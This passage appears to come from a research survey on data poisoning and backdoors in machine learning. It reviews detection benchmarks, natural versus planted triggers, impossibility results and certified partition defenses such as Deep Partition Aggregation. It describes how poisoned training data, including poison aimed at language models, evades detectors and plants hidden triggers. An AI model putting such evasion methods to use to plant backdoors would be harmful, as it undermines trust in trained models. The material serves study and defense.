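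The attack still left the defender some usable information. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on real examples of the poison to distinguish clean data from data for each of the four targets. It was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, but filtering with it stopped one of the four attacks completely. Questioning the trained model worked better. The researchers asked models about their favorite things and had a second model check the answers for signs of poisoning. It flagged the version without a trigger in every test, but also wrongly flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. Questioning was much less effective against the version with a trigger.

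Phantom Transfer shows that inspecting examples one at a time can fail even when the inspector knows the attack, but it does not prove that every inspection must fail. Draganov and colleagues do not know which features of the text carry the preference, so it is hard to tell whether a better filter could find them. They suggest comparing a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning.

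### How reliable are the published results?

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading conferences. About 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K, a much larger set of photographs. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. (The review's introduction puts it more harshly and claims that researchers almost never test defenses against attackers who know of them, which its own count contradicts.)

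Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, without tuning the defenses for each dataset. Spectral signatures did poorly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 images each. The attack success rate after the defense averaged 41% at η = 0.5% and 95% at η = 20% across several attacks and networks.

Most of these poison fractions are extreme for a detector that examines one class at a time. If an attacker gives 1% of CIFAR-100 the same label, those 500 images make up about half of the class. At η = 20%, they outnumber the clean images by about 20 to 1. The guarantee of Tran and colleagues requires the poison to be a minority of its class, so only the figure for η = 0.5% tests the method under its own assumptions, and many attacks still evaded detection at that fraction.

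Results also varied between identical runs. When Abad and colleagues repeated one attack ten times, the success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defenses. Differences between papers are larger still, as the share of Adap-Blend poison that each detector found shows:

| Test | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, original attack paper | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
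| Qi and colleagues, Confusion Training paper | 51.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.2% |
| *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, first setting | 24.3% | 0% | 99.2% | – |
| The same paper, second setting | 15.1% | 0% | 47.2% | – |
| *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, ordinary training | – | 88.3% | 99.8% | – |

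SCAn found between none and nearly all of the poison, but in the test where it found nearly all, it also flagged 13.5% of the clean images. Results are inconsistent even for BadNets, the simplest attack. Activation clustering found all of the BadNets poison in the original tests by Qi and colleagues and none of it in the first setting of the activation-gradient paper. The setups differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but a fundamental limit on detection would not depend on the setup.

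Abad and colleagues found that only about 5% of the papers report how long a defense takes to run, so the published results offer little evidence on whether defenders could detect more poison with more computing time.

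## Can a planted trigger be told apart from a natural feature of the data?

Suppose the same training set could have come from either honest data collection or an attack. A detector that uses only the training set must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), backdoors create this situation whenever the defender assumes nothing about the data or the attack, because a trigger is then indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

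### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the label "cat" unchanged. Networks trained on these photographs were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. An attacker can therefore use an ordinary object as a trigger and keep every label correct. Someone who likes photographing cats in hats could have contributed similar pictures innocently, and the network would have learned the same association. The pasted hats looked only somewhat realistic, so a detector could have searched for signs of editing. Khaddaj and colleagues expect better tools to remove those signs, and their argument applies fully only to an attacker who has such tools. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026), in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, similarly plant everyday noises as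 triggers.

A tennis ball works as a trigger in ImageNet even though nobody altered the data. Adding a small one to another picture can make a network classify the picture as "tennis ball". Trigger-like behavior therefore doesn't prove that anyone attacked the training set. This example is less alarming than the hat because the label correctly describes an object in the picture.

Liu, Lee and colleagues found in 2019 that adding deer antlers to CIFAR-10 images from other classes makes networks more likely to classify them as deer. Antlers also help identify real deer, so a defense that removed every image with this "trigger" would remove evidence the network needs.

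More computing time does not help, because the defender cannot recover from the data where a pattern came from. It does not help in the proof by Hanneke and colleagues either, where the defender cannot recover the correct labels of rare inputs whose labels were forged.

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples and a definition, not a theorem about computational difficulty. They define a feature as any function that gives 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest. "Contains a red square" and "contains cat ears" are both features under this definition, which does not distinguish planted features from natural ones.

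### Knowing the clean distribution exactly

A formal result came a year later. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider a detector that must decide whether a fraction η of a training set came from a second, poisoned distribution. The detector knows the clean distribution exactly and has unlimited computing time. The two distributions may overlap by a small amount β. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is a pair of distributions on which it does no better than a coin flip. If the number is finite but large, the detector needs a training set of at least about

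> √(β · |X| · ln(1/(2α))),

where |X| is the number of possible examples and α is the error rate the defender will accept. For β = 0.1% and α = 10%, this comes to about 10³⁶⁹⁷ images in the format of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is only about 60.

A simple hard case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the clean data is pure noise, with every possible image equally likely, and the attacker draws the poisoned images from a secret, random thousandth of all possible images. Each poisoned image looks like noise, and only repeated images would reveal the secret set. As in the birthday problem, repeats are rare until the number of images drawn approaches the square root of the size of the set they are drawn from.

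However, photographs are very different from noise, and the theorem does not require the poison to plant a working backdoor. No network could learn to recognize a random set of images that have nothing in common. The theorem proves that knowing the clean distribution is not enough in general to detect poison, but it leaves open whether an attacker can hide effective poison among photographs. Pichler and colleagues also proved that poison can be detected when there are few possible examples. With ten possible examples and η = 10%, a training set of about 26,500 is enough for a 10% error rate. They conclude, as do Khaddaj and colleagues, that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the data or the attack.

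### What each family of defenses assumes

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by what each defense assumes. The last row of the table adds their own detector. Neural Cleanse searches a trained network for small triggers. Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), by Jin, Sun and Rinard, looks for groups of training examples where training on one group does not help the network classify the others.

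| Assumption | Defenses that rely on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean representations form separate groups | Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE | An adaptive attack mixes the groups |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | Neural Cleanse | The attacker uses a large but ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones | ISPL | The attacker keeps the correct labels, so poisoned images still help the network learn their class |
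| Features more common than the poison are enough for good accuracy | Partition defenses | Accuracy also depends on rare features |
| The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | The detector of Khaddaj and colleagues | A natural feature is stronger, or the trigger's effect has leveled off |

The attacker chooses the trigger's form and the labels, and so can easily violate assumptions about them. But the attacker cannot change whether accuracy depends on rare features, because that is a property of the task. Khaddaj and colleagues wanted an assumption that an attacker could violate only by weakening the attack.

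### Looking for the strongest feature

The support of a feature is the set of training examples that have it. For a backdoor, this includes all the poisoned examples. To measure a feature's effect, Khaddaj and colleagues use the margin, which is the network's score for an example's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The output function g(k) is the average margin on examples with the feature when the network has trained on exactly k other examples with it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

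> s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

For instance, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images the attacker's label. They then trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data, so that k varied by chance. The margin on images with the square rose steadily with k, while the margin on clean images stayed the same.

They assume that the trigger is stronger, by at least some amount δ, than every other feature with the same number of supporting examples. They compare the strengths at the number of supporting examples that an average training subset contains. The detector works as follows:

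1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the suspect data.
2. For each image, fit a datamodel, a formula that predicts the margin on that image by adding up one weight for each example in the training subset.
3. Look for a group of images that raise one another's margins much more than other images do. Start from a random group and keep swapping images in and out while this improves the result.
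4. Repeat the search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
5. Score each image by how often it ends up in the final groups, with more credit for small groups.
6. Remove the 10% of images with the highest scores and train a new network.

The guarantee covers an ideal version of the third step. Let p be the number of poisoned examples, n the size of the training set, ε the datamodels' mean squared error and C a constant. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the poisoned examples are the unique best group of size p if

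> δ > 2pC · √ε · n^(1/4).

This condition is extremely strict. Because any function counts as a feature, every group of p images is the support of some feature, including the poisoned group with one image swapped for a clean one. That swap lowers the strength by only about 2/p of its value, so δ cannot be larger than this. Suppose 500 poisoned images raise the margin by 10 in equal steps. With C = 1, the datamodels' typical error would then have to be below about five billionths, which is far more accurate than anyone could expect from a linear formula for a neural network. The lemma guarantees finding every poisoned image and no clean ones, though, and a defender can manage with less. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one could allow only "valid" features, which could make δ larger, but the defender would then have to decide which features are valid.

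Finding the best group is also NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast in every case. A commercial solver took several days on a simplified version. This difficulty applies to one detection method and does not show that detecting poison is hard in general.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. Four mislabeled the poisoned images, and four were clean-label attacks, which keep the correct labels. Two of the clean-label attacks also distorted the images to make the network rely more on the trigger. The table shows accuracy on test images with the trigger, so a low figure means the backdoor works. On ordinary test images, the undefended networks scored 86% to 87%.

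| Attack | Reported η | No defense | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, first setup | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, first setup | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Wrong labels, second setup | 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Wrong labels, second setup | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Correct labels, distorted images | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
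| Correct labels, distorted images | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, undistorted images | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Correct labels, undistorted images | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The strongest-feature detector stopped every attack, but ISPL did slightly better in the first six tests. In the last two, the poisoned images were ordinary, correctly labeled pictures with a trigger added. They probably helped the network learn their class, which violates ISPL's assumption.

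The detector also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, leaving it below that of every other defense in all eight tests, perhaps partly because the detector discards a tenth of the data. Training 100,000 networks to check one dataset is impractical for anything much larger than CIFAR-10. The tests used standard attacks, so they do not show how the detector would handle hats in ImageNet or an attacker who knows the detector is in use.

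### Does a weaker trigger matter?

An attacker could evade this detector with a trigger weaker than some natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a more effective trigger, so a defender would have no reason to look for the planted one instead.

One of their experiments shows a gap in this reply. In the second row of the table, the attack cut accuracy on triggered images to 12.9%, close to complete success, yet the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. A random half of the data already contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. The backdoor's effect depends on the total rise in the margin, but the detector measures the slope at only one point. The total rise guarantees a steep slope somewhere, but not necessarily at that point.

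When the networks were trained on random halves of the data, the strength estimates barely separated poisoned images from clean ones, scoring 60.9 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random subsets of 30% instead, which raised the score to 99.3. But they knew which images were poisoned, so they could see that the first setting had failed. A defender would have to try several subset sizes, training a large set of networks for each. One size covers only a small part of the curve, because if 500 images are poisoned, random halves nearly always contain between 215 and 285 of them.

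A strong feature may also be useless as a trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where adding one picture of the breed to the training set quickly improves accuracy on it. A feature's strength measures its effect on training examples that already have it, but a trigger has to work when someone adds it to other images, as an attacker can do with a sticker on a stop sign but not with a dog breed. If the detector flags the rare breed, the defender loses useful data and leaves the backdoor in place.

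A planted trigger can still do harm even if a natural one is stronger. An attacker who can only submit training data may never see the finished network, and so may be unable to search it for natural weaknesses, but already knows the planted trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) draws a related distinction between natural weaknesses, which anyone could exploit, and the backdoors it constructs, which require a secret key.

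The reply is more convincing when natural triggers are plentiful and the attacker has the trained network. Removing a planted trigger then gives little protection, because the attacker can use a natural one.

### Natural backdoors in ordinary data

Natural triggers seem to be plentiful. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports 315 backdoors in 54 models that their developers had trained normally, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one image network assign 93.8% of the ImageNet validation images to a single class. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6%. Adding the word "tomatoes" made a model that judges film reviews misjudge 90% of test reviews.

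Tao and colleagues found these triggers by searching each model for inputs that mislead it, so some of them might be quirks of a particular model. An earlier version of the study, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), tested this possibility. Triggers built to fool three image networks also worked on other networks trained on the same data, which suggests that the data is an important cause.

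Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, searched unpoisoned ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, using statistical controls to exclude coincidences. Adding these patterns to images shifted predictions in the expected direction across several network designs. This is more direct evidence that ordinary data contain trigger-like features, although shifting predictions is a weaker effect than reliably controlling the answer.

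Ordinary datasets also contain objects that could be made into triggers. Researchers have developed a way to find such objects in widely used image collections, along with the classes they could poison. An attacker would still have to relabel the images that contain the object, so the unmodified collections do not contain a working backdoor.

Natural triggers cause false alarms in practice. TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, held competitions to find backdoors in trained models. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in one round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. One scanner wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 when it allowed triggers of up to 3,200 pixels. Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defense papers test only backdoored models and do not report how often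 a defense flags a clean one.

### What a defender may know from elsewhere

The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues is about a defender who has only the training set. Real defenders often also know what clean data look like, where each example came from, or what its correct label is.

A trusted reference set can show that a feature is too common in the training set. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 cat pictures in the training set have hats, but only 10 of 2,000 trusted cat pictures from the same source do. At that rate, about 25 of the 5,000 would have hats, and chance cannot explain the other 225. The defender still does not know which pictures are planted but can remove all 250 with little loss. The comparison works only if the reference set comes from the same source and contains enough hats, and if the defender thinks to count them. It would not flag the tennis ball, because the ball has the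 same link to its label in the trusted pictures.

Trusted data is much less informative when used only to measure accuracy. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves that an ideal backdoor raises the error on clean data by at most the share of clean inputs that contain the trigger but don't belong to the attacker's chosen class. If that share is one in 10,000, the error rises by at most 0.01 percentage points, which ordinary testing would miss.

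*EX-RAY* also uses clean, labeled examples. For each suspicious trigger, it uses them to find the internal features that distinguish the two classes involved, then compares these with the features that the trigger activates. If they largely match, it classifies the trigger as natural. It would classify a bird's beak that turns a hummingbird into a junco as natural, but not a purple polygon that turns one traffic sign into another. Liu and colleagues report that the method removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, while misses increased by up to 30%. Clean examples often help to separate planted triggers from natural ones, but the method assumes that attackers do not build triggers from features of the target class.

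Records of where each example came from address the question most directly, because they can differ between a planted trigger and a natural pattern even when the images are identical. If one contributor supplied only 5% of the cat pictures but 240 of the 250 with hats, an innocent coincidence becomes much less likely. The records still don't show the contributor's motive, which might just be a fondness for hats. An attacker could also spread the pictures over many accounts or alter a trusted source. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) recommends careful data sourcing and checks on where models come from, but considers it impractical for a single organization to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

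Correcting the labels defeats attacks that rely on mislabeled examples, such as Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, because it breaks the link between the trigger and the class. The defender does not need to identify the trigger to do this, so the indistinguishability argument does not explain why detectors missed the poison in those two attacks.

Checking labels does not reveal a clean-label attack, because the cats in hats really are cats. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may not plant a backdoor by itself but can do so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model identify the trigger as the relevant feature. Testing the suspect examples one at a time, or as a separate set, could therefore miss the attack.

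Labeling new inputs can help even when all the training labels are correct. A defender who suspects that hats mislead the network can photograph dogs wearing them, check whether the network still recognizes the dogs, and add the pictures to the training set, labeled as dogs. This can weaken the false association whether an attacker planted it or it arose naturally, but the defender has to suspect the right feature first.

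## What do data-partition defenses guarantee, and how near are they to the limit?

Partition defenses limit how much any one training example can influence a prediction, so the defender can calculate how many examples an attacker would have to control to change that prediction. Unlike detectors, these defenses don't rely on a guess about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones.

### Deep Partition Aggregation

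Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced the partition defense on which most later ones build. It has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a whole number that depends only on that example. Divide it by k and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values.
2. Train a separate network on each part.
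3. Show a new input to all k networks and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

The hash ensures that adding or removing an example changes only one part. If the defender instead cut the dataset into consecutive blocks, removing one example would shift all the later ones and could change many blocks. The defender also sorts each part before training and fixes the random seed, so the same part always produces the same network.

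The guarantee follows from counting votes. An attacker who adds or removes r examples changes at most r parts, and therefore at most r votes. The most damaging way to change a vote is to move it from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the gap after the attack is at least v₁ − v₂ − 2r. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as r is no larger than

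> ⌊(v₁ − v₂ − t)/2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. This number is the certified radius, and the smallest value over all rival classes counts.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture, with 31 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and 7 for other classes. Half the gap between "cat" and "dog" is 9.5, which rounds down to a radius of 9. Nine changes leave "cat" ahead by at least 22 votes to 21, but a tenth could put "dog" ahead by 22 to 21. Replacing an image counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may fall in different parts.

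The defender never sees the clean dataset but can compute the guarantee from the suspect one. If the votes from the suspect dataset give a radius of 9, every dataset within nine changes of it leads to the same prediction. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made at most nine changes.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, because the defender can count the votes on the input as it arrives, including any trigger. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that this holds only if the trigger does not work on networks trained on clean data. The certificate guarantees only the answer that clean data would have given, so if a trigger such as a tennis ball misleads networks trained on clean data, it will also mislead the vote.

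The certified radius does not depend on the VC dimension, so it can be informative for a network of any size. The guarantee of Hanneke and colleagues for a similar vote does depend on it. The radius doesn't show that the prediction is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly with at least a given radius.

### The price of a large radius

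A vote among k networks cannot certify more than k/2 changes. To certify 250 changes regardless of how ties are broken, a defender needs at least 501 networks that all agree, each trained on about 1/501 of the data. For CIFAR-10, that is about 100 images per network, or ten per class.

The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the largest number of added or removed training images for which they could certify correct answers on at least half the test images.

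| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

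The method works well on MNIST, where a network can learn a fair amount about handwritten digits from 50 examples. It works much less well on CIFAR-10, where the vote with 50 parts is right only 70.2% of the time, compared with 92% to 93% for the networks that Tran and colleagues trained on the whole dataset. Using 250 parts raises the maximum radius from 25 to 125, but the vote then misclassifies nearly half the images.

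Levine and Feizi did much better against an attacker who can change labels but not images. In that setting, all the networks can share features learned from the full set of unlabeled images, and the defender has to divide only the labels. With 1,000 parts, each network saw 50 CIFAR-10 labels and was right 75.8% of the time. The vote was right 89.0% of the time, and for half the test images it could withstand 392 changed labels. Partitioning therefore seems to hurt accuracy on CIFAR-10 mostly because each network has to learn image features from a small part of the data.

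Telling handwritten 1s from 7s is an extreme case. The unlabeled images form two clusters that nearly match the two digits, so one label is enough to name both clusters. Levine and Feizi gave each of the 13,007 labels its own vote. The resulting classifier was right 95.5% of the time and could withstand 5,952 changed labels, or 45.8% of the total.

### Rare but useful examples

Suppose a training set contains 200 pictures of an unusual breed of cat, and without them the vote would classify such a cat as a dog. Removing those 200 pictures changes the prediction, so any valid certificate for that prediction must have a radius below 200. A prediction certified against 250 changes cannot depend on any group of 250 or fewer examples, whether those examples are accurate or misleading.

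Partitioning usually loses even more. If the defender spreads the 200 pictures over 501 parts at random, only about 165 parts will contain any of them, so most networks will never see the breed. For a majority of the networks to learn from a group of examples, and so carry the vote, a majority of the parts must each contain enough of those examples to teach a network something.

Relying only on common features seems reasonable for classifying handwritten digits, but not for a model that people expect to answer questions about obscure facts. If a language model were certified against 250 poisoned documents, the number used to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, none of its certified answers could depend on 250 or fewer documents.

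### Finite Aggregation and later variants

The basic certificate assumes that every changed example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives a way to show that the attacker often can't do that much.

Their method splits the data into kd parts, where the defender chooses d (not the VC dimension here). It then copies each part into d of kd overlapping training sets and trains a network on each set. With k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 parts and 1,600 networks. Each network still trains on a fiftieth of the data, and each example is still used to train a fiftieth of the networks.

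The gain comes from knowing which 32 networks an example can affect. Suppose 20 of them vote "cat", 8 vote "dog" and 4 vote for something else. If the attacker makes all 32 vote "dog", the gap between "cat" and "dog" narrows by two for each of the 20 cat votes and by one for each of the 4 others, while the 8 dog votes don't change it. The total is 44, but the basic certificate would have to allow for 64. To certify a prediction against r changes, the defender adds up the r largest such totals and checks that the sum does not close the gap.

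The largest improvements were modest:

| Dataset | Added or removed images | Certified accuracy, basic method | Certified accuracy, Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, k = 1,200 | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, k = 50 | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| GTSRB, k = 100 | 15 | 30.2% | 35.0% |

Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, but the defender had to train 32 times as many networks, or 38,400 for MNIST.

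These figures assume the attacker can choose a different set of changes for each test image. That assumption fits targeted poisoning, but an attacker who wants to cause many errors must use one set of changes for all the images. Wang and colleagues measured the difference for a single change on CIFAR-10, using the basic method with 50 parts. The vote was certifiably correct on 67.9% of images when each was considered separately, and no single change could push its overall accuracy below 68.8%.

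Other defenses change the voting or the splitting. Wang and Feizi describe Run-off Election, which adds a second round of voting and increases the certified radius of both methods above. Temporal Aggregation divides the data by when the defender collected it, so it can certify against an attacker who started late or was active only briefly.

Two papers from 2026 extend certificates to new kinds of data and attack. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* applies partitioning to generated text, treating each token, or piece of a word, as a separate prediction. It also gives a collective certificate, which bounds how many of a group of predictions an attacker can change with one budget. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* adapts the method to networks of linked items, where an attacker may change both links and labels.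 The defender assigns each link or label to exactly one part, so changing it affects only one vote.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) questions whether a defender needs so many parts. The basic certificate assumes that one poisoned example is enough to flip a network's vote. The paper's method, EnsembleCert, instead uses each network's inner workings to calculate how many changed labels its vote can withstand. If each of five unanimous networks can withstand nine, for example, an attacker must change at least 30 labels to flip three votes, so the guarantee covers 29 changes, compared with two under the basic certificate. In the paper's tests, a few robust networks gave stronger guarantees than splitting the data into a very large number of parts. In some cases, splitting the data hid how robust a single network would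 have been. So far, the method covers only changed labels and very wide networks.

### Partitioning at the scale of ImageNet

Wang and Feizi tested the basic method on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. When they split the data into k parts, they divided the width of each network's layers by √k. Training time is roughly proportional to the square of the width, so training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one large network trained on all the data. Classifying new pictures took several times longer than with the single large network.

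Accuracy fell sharply as the number of networks grew. A single network chose the right class 52.5% of the time, a vote among three networks 35.9%, and a vote among sixteen 18.3%. The loss was smaller on an easier task that let the method name 100 of the 1,000 classes. The right class was among those 100 97.0% of the time with a single network and 83.2% with sixteen.

Voting did not make up for weak networks. One network trained on a sixteenth of the data was right 10.9% of the time, so the vote added only about seven percentage points. Wang and Feizi therefore suggest estimating the largest workable k by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples one network needs for acceptable accuracy. A defender can find that number by training one network on a small share of the data.

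They also tested backdoors that made far more changes than the certificate covers, which is at most eight with sixteen networks. They put a black square on randomly chosen pictures and gave all those pictures the same class label. The table compares attack success rates for a 16-by-16-pixel square and a single pixel.

| Poisoned images | Large square, one network | Large square, 16 parts | One pixel, one network | One pixel, 16 parts |
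|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 3,843 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 80.9% | 2.1% |

After partitioning, each part has about the same fraction of poisoned images as the full training set, but only about a sixteenth as many of them. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn a trigger, the attacker has to supply that number to most of the parts. This explains why partitioning helped so much against the faint trigger. An attacker can respond by adding enough poisoned images to reach that number in most parts. The large square succeeded almost every time once each part contained about 80 copies.

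### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that there is little room for a cleverer defense to avoid these drawbacks. For a given test input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the label correctly with a fixed probability, such as 75%. Suppose the defender has N examples, and the attacker knows the clean distribution and can both add and remove examples. They conjecture that the attacker can reduce any learner to guessing on that input with on the order of N/n changes.

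If n is 1,000 and N is 50,000, this lethal dose is around 50 examples, up to an unknown constant. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore their training data. The tolerable poison fraction is of order 1/n, whereas under the d·η bound of Hanneke and colleagues it is of order 1/d for the worst distribution. Because n depends on the task and test input, it can be much smaller than a network's VC dimension d.

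The main argument compares two possible sources of data, U and V, that call for different answers on the test input. Their total variation distance, δ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. A standard result, the coupling lemma, makes it possible to draw an example from U and one from V together so that the two differ only with probability δ. This has two consequences:

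- **For the learner:** If someone draws n such pairs, the chance that any pair differs is at most nδ. Otherwise, the datasets from U and V are identical. To tell U from V reliably, a learner therefore needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples.
- **For the attacker:** Given N examples from U, the attacker replaces each with its partner from V. On average, only δN examples change, and the result is distributed exactly like a clean dataset from V. Every learner then behaves as it would if V were the truth.

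If δ is 1%, a learner needs at least on the order of 100 examples, and an attacker must change 1% of the dataset. The two results match the conjecture if about 1/δ examples are also enough for the learner.

They are enough when the learner can only memorize, as in the earlier dataset of 50,000 examples with about 75 of each of 667 unrelated kinds of input. A learner with n clean examples knows the label of a given kind if it has seen that kind at least once, and otherwise has to guess. Its chance of being right is

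> 1 − ½(1 − 1/667)ⁿ,

which reaches 75% at n = 462. The attacker removes all 75 or so copies of the kind in question, after which the data contain no information about its label and every learner must guess. The conjecture's N/n is 108, which is of the same order as 75. With m kinds of input instead of 667, n grows in proportion to m and the number of copies shrinks in proportion to 1/m, so the match holds in general.

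However, about 1/δ examples are not always enough. Telling a coin that lands heads 50.5% of the time from one that does so 49.5% of the time takes about 10,000 tosses, although δ is only 1%. With a million tosses, N/n is 100, but an attacker would have to turn about 5,000 heads into tails to reverse the majority. The conjecture is therefore too pessimistic for labels this noisy. Wang and colleagues also treat Gaussian classes as a proved case, but their proof has the same gap, because it gives a lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs without showing that this many are enough.

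### Partitioning is optimal up to a constant if the conjecture holds

Suppose a defender divides N training examples into parts of n examples each, where n is just large enough for a network trained on one part to predict correctly more often than not. The winning class then leads by a fixed share of the N/n votes, so the certified radius is a fixed share of N/n. If the conjecture holds, no defense can do better than a constant multiple of N/n, so partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided its networks learn from as few examples as possible.

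In the example with 667 kinds of input, the defender would split the data into 108 parts of about 463 examples each. About half of the parts contain the kind being tested and vote correctly, while the other half guess and split evenly. The vote is about 81 to 27, which gives a radius of about 27. Removing 75 examples defeats every possible learner, so partitioning is within a factor of three of the limit in this example.

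According to this argument, a stronger defense requires a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with a stronger method of data augmentation, which creates altered copies of training images, for example by rotating them or changing their colors. Networks then reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB, so the data could be split into more parts without a loss of accuracy. The number of changes that the vote could certifiably withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on GTSRB. The researchers also changed the learning rate and batch size and trained for at least three times as many passes, so augmentation may not account for all of the improvement.

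Wang and colleagues also examined a defense that seemed to contradict the conjecture. In earlier tests, nearest-neighbor classifiers had withstood much more poison than the partition defense when low accuracy was acceptable. These classifiers compared images by hand-designed features that capture the directions of edges, while the partition defense had to learn its features from the data. The partition defense became about as robust when they gave it the same edge features, so the advantage had come from knowledge built into those features.

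Nobody knows the smallest n for photographs, so the conjecture gives no firm limit for CIFAR-10. If its constant is about 1, a defense could withstand 150 poisoned images among 50,000 only if some learner needed at most about 330 images. Levine and Feizi's networks were right only 35.2% of the time when trained on 200 images. But with features learned from unlabeled images, 50 labels were enough for 75.8% accuracy. If a defender had equally good features from a trusted source, the same vote-counting method would certify half the test images against nearly 400 added or removed images. The lethal dose therefore depends heavily on what the defender knows before seeing the suspect data.

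### Attacks that exceed a certificate

An adaptive attack cannot break a valid certificate. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the hash, the networks and every training example, and it covers every possible set of changes up to the certified radius. The attacker can still make more changes than the certificate covers.

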